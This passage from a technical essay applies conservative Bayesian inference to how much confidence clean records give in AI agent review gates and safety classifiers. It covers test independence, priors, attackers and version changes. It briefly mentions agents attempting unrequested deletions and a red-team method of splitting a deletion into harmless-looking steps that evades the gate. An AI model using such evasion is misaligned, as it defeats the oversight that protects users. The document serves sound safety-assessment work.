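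As the assessor adds more intervals, the worst case moves towards the ordinary Bayesian answer. One well-chosen interval can greatly reduce the testing needed. In the example that needed 830 clean demands, the 10% of doubt all sits just above 0.1%. If the assessor can show that a gate which misses its goal is usually badly broken, so that half of the doubt belongs to pfds above 10%, about 60 clean demands are enough, because such high pfds are easy to rule out. Because this extra belief reduces the testing so much, the evidence for it deserves as much scrutiny as θ itself.

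### Doubt about independent tests

The formulas so far assume that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this by using a model with one extra number, λ, the chance that a miss is followed by another miss. If λ equals the pfd, the demands are independent. If λ is higher, successes and failures come in runs. If λ is 1, every demand has the same outcome as the first. A safeguard with a pfd of x then has a clean record of any length with probability 1 − x, so a long clean record is no stronger evidence than a short one.

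An assessor who can't rule out such runs gives them a probability φ. In Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the worst prior assigns that probability to a pfd just above p with λ at 1. When φ is less than 1 − θ, and leaving aside the possibility that misses make further misses less likely, the worst-case confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + φ(1 − p) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)^n]

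The middle term does not shrink as n grows. The table applies the formula to the running example, with θ at 90%, a goal of 0.01% and a claim of 0.1%.

| Clean demands | No doubt | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 2,200 | 98.5% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% | 11% |

With 5% doubt, confidence never reaches 95%. It peaks at about 2,200 demands and then falls, even though the safeguard has missed nothing. A safeguard with a pfd of 0.01% should miss about five demands in 50,000, so when it misses none, a problem with the test becomes a better explanation than a safeguard as good as we hoped. The tests may all be easy, or whoever checks the results may not recognise misses. A set of 50,000 planted threats that a model generated from a few templates could have both problems.

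A few misses can therefore help, because they show that the test can detect failure and that one success doesn't guarantee the next. Later successes can then raise confidence again. If the record has no misses, the assessor needs other evidence, such as an independent check of the labels or a test with new kinds of threat. Allowing for the possibility that one miss might make others less likely has almost no effect on the confidence a clean record supports.

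A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on a program's failure probability. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a program passes 100,000 tests. The 99% confidence bound on its failure probability is about 0.005% if the tests are certainly independent, but 10% if the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about their independence. This worst case is extreme, since few real test sets are perfect copies of a single test, but it still shows that an assessor should work on varying the tests before adding more.

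### An illustration with a review gate

Zhao and colleagues report that researchers have used CBI in safety arguments for deep learning. Salako and Muhammad apply it to the vehicle monitor that allows or stops each manoeuvre. The following case applies it to an AI review gate. The company and all the numbers are hypothetical.

The company's agents sometimes try to delete things the user didn't ask them to. No attacker is involved. The company wants to claim with 95% confidence that its gate misses at most 5% of these attempts, so p is 5%.

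The first step is to test the gate with planted threats. It misses 4 of 1,000 varied destructive commands, which gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on its miss rate. A reasonable goal is therefore 1%, and we set ε to that value. The gate may not do equally well on real demands, so θ has to be the probability that it does.

To choose θ, the company's experts start from 90%, because nine of the ten earlier safeguards it tested this way did about as well in use as their planted tests suggested. The red team then reports a way of splitting a deletion into harmless-looking steps that gets past the gate every time. The experts think an agent would seldom do this by accident, but they still lower θ to 80%. They write the number down before anyone looks at the operational record, so that the record can't influence the prior and then be counted again as evidence.

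For the operational record, a simple rule selects every command that could delete or overwrite data, whether or not the gate blocked it. Over three months it selects 4,000 commands. Experts who do not know which commands the gate blocked judge 40 of the 4,000 to be demands, and the gate had blocked all 40. Following Salako and Muhammad, the company uses only records from one stable set of conditions, here one version of the gate and one kind of work. The claim covers only commands that the rule can select.

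Putting these numbers into the formula without any doubt about independence gives

0.8 × 0.99^40 / (0.8 × 0.99^40 + 0.2 × 0.95^40) = 95.4%

The company can only just make its claim. With the 40 real demands alone, the rule of three would give an upper bound no better than about 7%, and reaching 5% would take 59 demands. Pooling the 40 with the 1,000 planted demands would give a bound of about 0.9%, but the testers would have invented over 96% of the cases behind it. Including red-team attempts would make a pooled figure too high, because red-teamers look for cases that the gate misses.

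The company then changes one input at a time to see what the claim rests on.

| Change | Worst-case confidence that pfd is at most 5% |
|---|---|
| None | 95.4% |
| θ is 50% instead of 80% | 83.9% |
| The goal is 2% instead of 1% | 93.3% |
| There is a 5% doubt about independence | 88.9% |
| The 40 demands are 20 pairs of near-copies | 90.1% |
| One of the 40 was a miss, and outages set a lower limit of 0.1% | 36% |
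| One of the 40 was a miss, and there is no lower limit | 0% |

Every change takes the company below 95%, so the claim is fragile. The labels matter most, since one mistaken verdict among the 40 would invalidate the claim. If there really was one miss, the company would need about 110 demands in total to reach 95% again, even with the lower limit. Before publishing, it should collect more real demands and have a second team judge the commands that the gate allowed. With 72 clean demands, the claim would hold even with θ at 50%, provided the demands are independent.

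### Priors that nobody believes

In the simplest case, the worst prior allows the pfd only two values, exactly ε and just above p. No engineer believes this about a real gate, so it seems odd to base a probability on it.

Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints. The worst prior does not represent those beliefs "per se" and only shows how bad things could be without contradicting them. Some people find a confidence of zero absurd for a program that has handled almost every demand. Salako and Muhammad give them a similar reply, that the stated beliefs are too weak to rule out a very unfavourable explanation.

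The reply is convincing when the decision is whether to accept a safeguard, which is how Salako and Muhammad frame the problem. If even the worst case is acceptable, nobody needs to argue about the shape of the prior. The reply is less convincing when an operator is choosing between two gates or deciding how much to spend on improving one, because the gate with the better worst case may just have a longer record. For those decisions, the operator should also look at a realistic estimate, perhaps from a beta prior, and state which assumptions it adds.

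### Where θ comes from

CBI needs fewer prior beliefs than ordinary Bayesian methods, but its results depend heavily on those few. Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on a prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating θ from similar systems that passed similar checks, using the fraction that turned out to meet the goal after long use. They would then lower that estimate to allow for flaws in the data.

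An AI company would find this difficult. It would need about 300 real demands without a miss to establish that one earlier safeguard had a pfd below 1% in use, and about 3,000 to do so for ten safeguards, far more than the 40 in the illustration. In practice the history would consist of rough impressions, and the experts who supply θ may work for the company that wants to make the claim.

The method's developers have only partial answers to this. Zhao and his co-authors propose getting strong prior beliefs from simple safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, but leave open how to justify beliefs strong enough for self-driving cars. Salako and Zhao call eliciting prior beliefs an open problem for Bayesian methods in general and recommend sensitivity analysis. Salako and Muhammad suggest letting experts give a range instead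 of a single probability. In the failure-free formula, confidence always rises with θ, so the assessor can use the bottom of the range. If experts can agree only that θ is between 50% and 90%, the company in the illustration has 83.9% confidence in its claim.

An assessor who can't defend any value of θ should leave it out and use the rule of three. CBI at least shows what assessors disagree about. Two people who argue over whether θ is 50% or 80% know what evidence would settle it, which they may not if they had instead chosen different beta priors.

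### Demands from attackers

All of these calculations assume that the pfd is fixed and can be estimated from past demands. Salako and Zhao require testers to draw cases with the same probabilities as in real operation, but attackers keep changing those probabilities.

When a model is in doubt, the developers generally build a slightly broader one and check whether the conclusion still holds, as they did for independence. Their broader model doesn't solve this problem, because it still assumes a constant pfd. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that it can't describe failure probabilities that change over time, and suggest that a different measure, such as the chance of getting through a future period without failure, may be more suitable in that case. Restricting the record to one stable set of conditions helps only if attackers stay within those conditions.

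CBI is therefore much better suited to a gate that catches an agent's honest mistakes than to a filter that faces determined people. For the filter, an assessor can include the possibility of a new attack directly in the claim. If there is a 10% chance that a working jailbreak will spread during the next month and push the pfd above 5%, the assessor can be at most 90% confident that the pfd will stay at or below 5% for that month, however many past demands the filter has stopped.

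## Does the record still count after the safeguard is changed?

The company in the last illustration based its claim on 40 clean demands on one version of its gate. If it releases a new version the next day, those demands are evidence about a version that no longer runs. The strictest response is to restart the count from zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, note that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this is too strict, because a small change seldom ruins a system's reliability. The old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how relevant.

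Plant engineers can largely avoid the problem by rarely changing their protection systems. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) describes a traditional rule of changing the critical functions of such systems as little as possible, because every change undermines confidence that took expensive work to build. If nobody alters a system for ten years, all the evidence from those years is about a single design. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, by contrast, retrains its classifiers every 24 hours. At 50 malware demands a year, collecting 300 demands would take six years and span about 2,190 versions, most of which would never face a demand.

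### What each kind of change does

| Change | Effect on the old record |
|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | It may stop demands that the old one missed and miss others that the old one stopped |
| Stricter threshold on the same scores | It still stops everything the old setting stopped, so the old record is valid but slightly pessimistic |
| Looser threshold on the same scores | Some demands that the old setting stopped now get through |
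| Reworded policy text | The same model may judge the same command differently |
| New model behind the classifier | The verdicts come from a different system |
| New model behind the agent | The gate is the same, but the agent attempts different actions |
| New users | The gate is the same, but the mix of demands may change |

Auto mode's users changed when it became the default in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. People who never chose the setting may give their agents different work from people who did.

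An unchanged gate can fail much more often when its users change. At the company that planted three kinds of threat, the gate missed 60% of excessive permissions, which made up 10% of demands, and its overall pfd was 11.5%. If new users raise the share of excessive permissions to 30% and destructive commands fall from 70% to 50% of demands, the pfd rises to 22.5%. The miss rate for each kind of threat may still hold, so a company that records results by kind can recalculate the overall pfd.

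Ariane 5 is a well-known case of reuse in a new environment. Its engineers took the inertial platform from Ariane 4, where it had worked. According to Bishop and colleagues, the first version of Ariane 5's control system had a 100% chance of destroying the rocket.

### Better on average, worse on some demands

After Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The next table starts with 1,000 attacks, of which the old version missed 12%. It applies the rates from Apollo's hidden set, where the new version stopped half of the attacks the old one had missed but missed 2% of those the old one had stopped.

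| | New version stopped | New version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version stopped | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Old version missed | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The average miss rate falls to 7.8%, but the new version misses 18 attacks that the old one stopped, so it is not at least as good as the old one on every demand.

Whether the change lowers the pfd depends on how good the gate was before. If the old version missed a share q of demands, and the same two rates apply, then

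new pfd = 0.5q + 0.02(1 − q)

The new probability of failure on demand (pfd) is lower than the old gate's miss rate, q, only if q is above about 4%. The new pfd would be about 10% for demands of which the old gate missed 17%, and about 2.5% for demands of which it missed 1%.

Carrying over a clean record is therefore especially risky. Suppose the old version had stopped 3,000 demands without a miss, which supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.1%. If the new version missed 2% of those demands, it would let 60 through. A 2% miss rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary demands, since Apollo designed its attacks to get past the gate.

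Some of the 18 may also be due to chance, since running the old version twice might produce a few changes in each direction. Anthropic could measure this by running the old version again on the same test and subtracting the changes that appear.

### How much credit the old record earns

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a new system that does the same job in the same environment as the old one and that engineers think is better. The assessor states how confident they are that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's. CBI then gives the worst case consistent with that confidence and with the assessor's beliefs about the old system.

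Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd is at most 0.1%, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. Before the new system has faced any demands, its worst-case chance of missing the next one is 11%, because it might fail every time if either belief is wrong. Ten clean demands reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. More clean demands never bring it below 0.1%, because both beliefs could be true with the old and new pfds at exactly 0.1%.

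Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who uses their beliefs about the old system's pfd as the prior for the new one will be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old gate's pfd is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If the assessor uses that prior for the new gate, 100 clean demands almost rule out 10%, and the expected pfd falls to 0.1%. But perhaps the new gate's pfd is 1% if the old one's was 10%, and 0.1% if the old one's was 0.1%. The new gate is then no worse in either case, but 100 clean demands are much weaker evidence against 1% than against 10%, and the expected pfd is 0.36%.

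Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new evidence a changed self-driving car needs before an assessor can be 95% confident that it causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the same claim about that version. The last column applies their formula to the gate from the previous section, which needed 830 demands without a failure to support a pfd of at most 0.1%.

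| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New clean miles for the car | New clean demands for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 240 |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 2,190 |

The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a strict engineering goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If they are 80% confident that it is no worse, the new version needs more evidence than the old one did. Even at 95% confidence, the gate would need about 910 new demands. If they can directly justify 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal, they can ignore the old record and require 830 new demands.

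In this model, a longer clean record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. If we are 99% confident that the new gate is no worse than the old one, and the new gate has not yet met any demands, 3,000 clean demands on the old gate support the claim with 98% confidence, but 50,000 support it with only 37%. The worst prior assigns the 1% of doubt to the case where the old gate is perfect and the new gate's failure rate is just above the limit. After 50,000 clean demands, a perfect old gate becomes a likely explanation, and under this prior a perfect old gate means the new one is above the limit.

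*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with a stronger assumption, called "unconditional improvement". The assessor must have the same confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. One way to justify this is to add an independent monitor that can only trigger a safety action, because the new system then fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed. Some doubt remains because added safety equipment occasionally makes a system less safe.

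Under this assumption, an extremely long clean record for the old version can raise confidence in the new one to φ, but no further until the new version faces demands of its own. In the running example, suppose the assessor is only 50% confident that either version meets the goal, but 90% confident in the improvement (φ = 90%). The new gate would then need 3,270 clean demands without the old record and 830 with it. If φ were 95%, the new gate would in theory need none with the old record. These reductions assume an old record of unlimited length, so a real record would reduce the number by less.

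Auto mode's hardening does not fit the assumption well. At the rates in Apollo's test, the new version is better if the old one missed more than 4% of demands and worse if it missed fewer, so confidence in the improvement depends on how good the old version was. A stricter threshold, or an extra filter that can only block, would fit the assumption much better.

### Extending use in stages

Developers often release a new system to a few users and extend its use if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" confidence and calculate how far each accident-free period can justify the next. They estimate the chance of getting through a limited future period without an accident, which is easier to support than a claim that the pfd is very low. In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some confidence that the system's pfd is zero and makes the most pessimistic assumption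 about its value if it isn't.

If that confidence is 92%, a period without accidents supports 95% confidence that there will be none during five times as much further operation. With a fixed number of vehicles, two months without accidents would be enough to justify the other ten months of a one-year trial, and a year without accidents would justify the next five years. If the assessor starts at 82%, the same 95% confidence covers only as much further operation as has already been completed, and at 50% it covers a fifth as much.

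The multiple applies to the amount of operation, which can grow faster than time. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of the time t since production began. The further time s that a clean period supports is then given by

(t + s)² = 6t²

so s is about 1.45t, and a clean year supports only about another year and a half. The use of an AI gate can grow much faster. If a company makes its gate the default after two clean months and demands rise tenfold, the same evidence supports just one month.

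The calculation also assumes that the pfd stays the same from one stage to the next. For frequently upgraded vehicles, Bishop and colleagues would apply the calculation only between upgrades, unless the developer can show that the changes do not reduce safety. They warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its pfd rise and fall without lasting improvement.

A learned classifier is also a poor fit for a method that starts from a pfd of zero. In that simple version, a single accident removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues allow a very small pfd instead, provided that failures remain unlikely over the period, but a gate that misses several per cent of demands cannot meet that condition. Staged release is still useful for such a gate because it limits the harm. In the million-action example, a gate that handled only 1% of the traffic would miss a dangerous action about once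 every six million actions, instead of 17 times per million. The company would still have to look for misses at each stage.

### Testing the new version against the old

The easiest check is to replay old challenges through the new version. This requires a log of the classifier's inputs, and Salako and Muhammad suggest recording these and the software version with every decision. If the new version misses 2% of what the old one stopped, replaying 83 correctly blocked challenges has a 19% chance of finding no misses. It takes about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

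A replay consists mostly of demands that the old version stopped, so it is good for finding new weaknesses but poor for measuring improvement. The developer may also have trained the new version on those cases. Old logs may lack information that the new version uses, such as the repository's state in the case of auto mode. Once the two versions give different verdicts, the rest of the recorded session no longer shows what the agent would have done under the new version.

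Planted threats can measure the new version's pfd without relying on the old record. The tester should run both versions on the same threats, because that makes a difference between them easier to detect. With 300 threats and the rates from Apollo's hidden set, the new version would stop about 18 that the old one missed and miss about five that the old one stopped. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. With a separate set of 300 for each version, the old one would miss about 36 and the new one about 23, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

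A tester can rerun a private set of cases after every release with little effort, even if releases are daily. But once the developer has adjusted the gate to those cases, the tester also needs new ones. Spending 50 hours on 300 new threats is feasible for a monthly release but not for a daily one.

The developer can also run both versions on live traffic and have people examine the cases where they disagree. In the million-action example, at the same rates, the new version would stop eight or nine of the 17 actions that the old one missed and miss about two that the old one stopped. If each version also wrongly blocks 4,000 harmless actions, and half of those are the same, reviewers would have about 4,000 disagreements to read instead of a million actions. They would not find the eight or nine dangerous actions that both versions allow, so this comparison can show which version is better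 but not the pfd of either.

During the changeover, the developer can run both versions and block any action that either one flags. In the table of 1,000 attacks, the 60 that both versions missed would get through, a miss rate of 6% compared with 7.8% for the new version alone. The combination is no worse than the old version on any demand, so the old record remains valid for it as long as the mix of demands stays the same. The developer has to pay for two classifiers, and if each blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the two together could block up to 0.8%.
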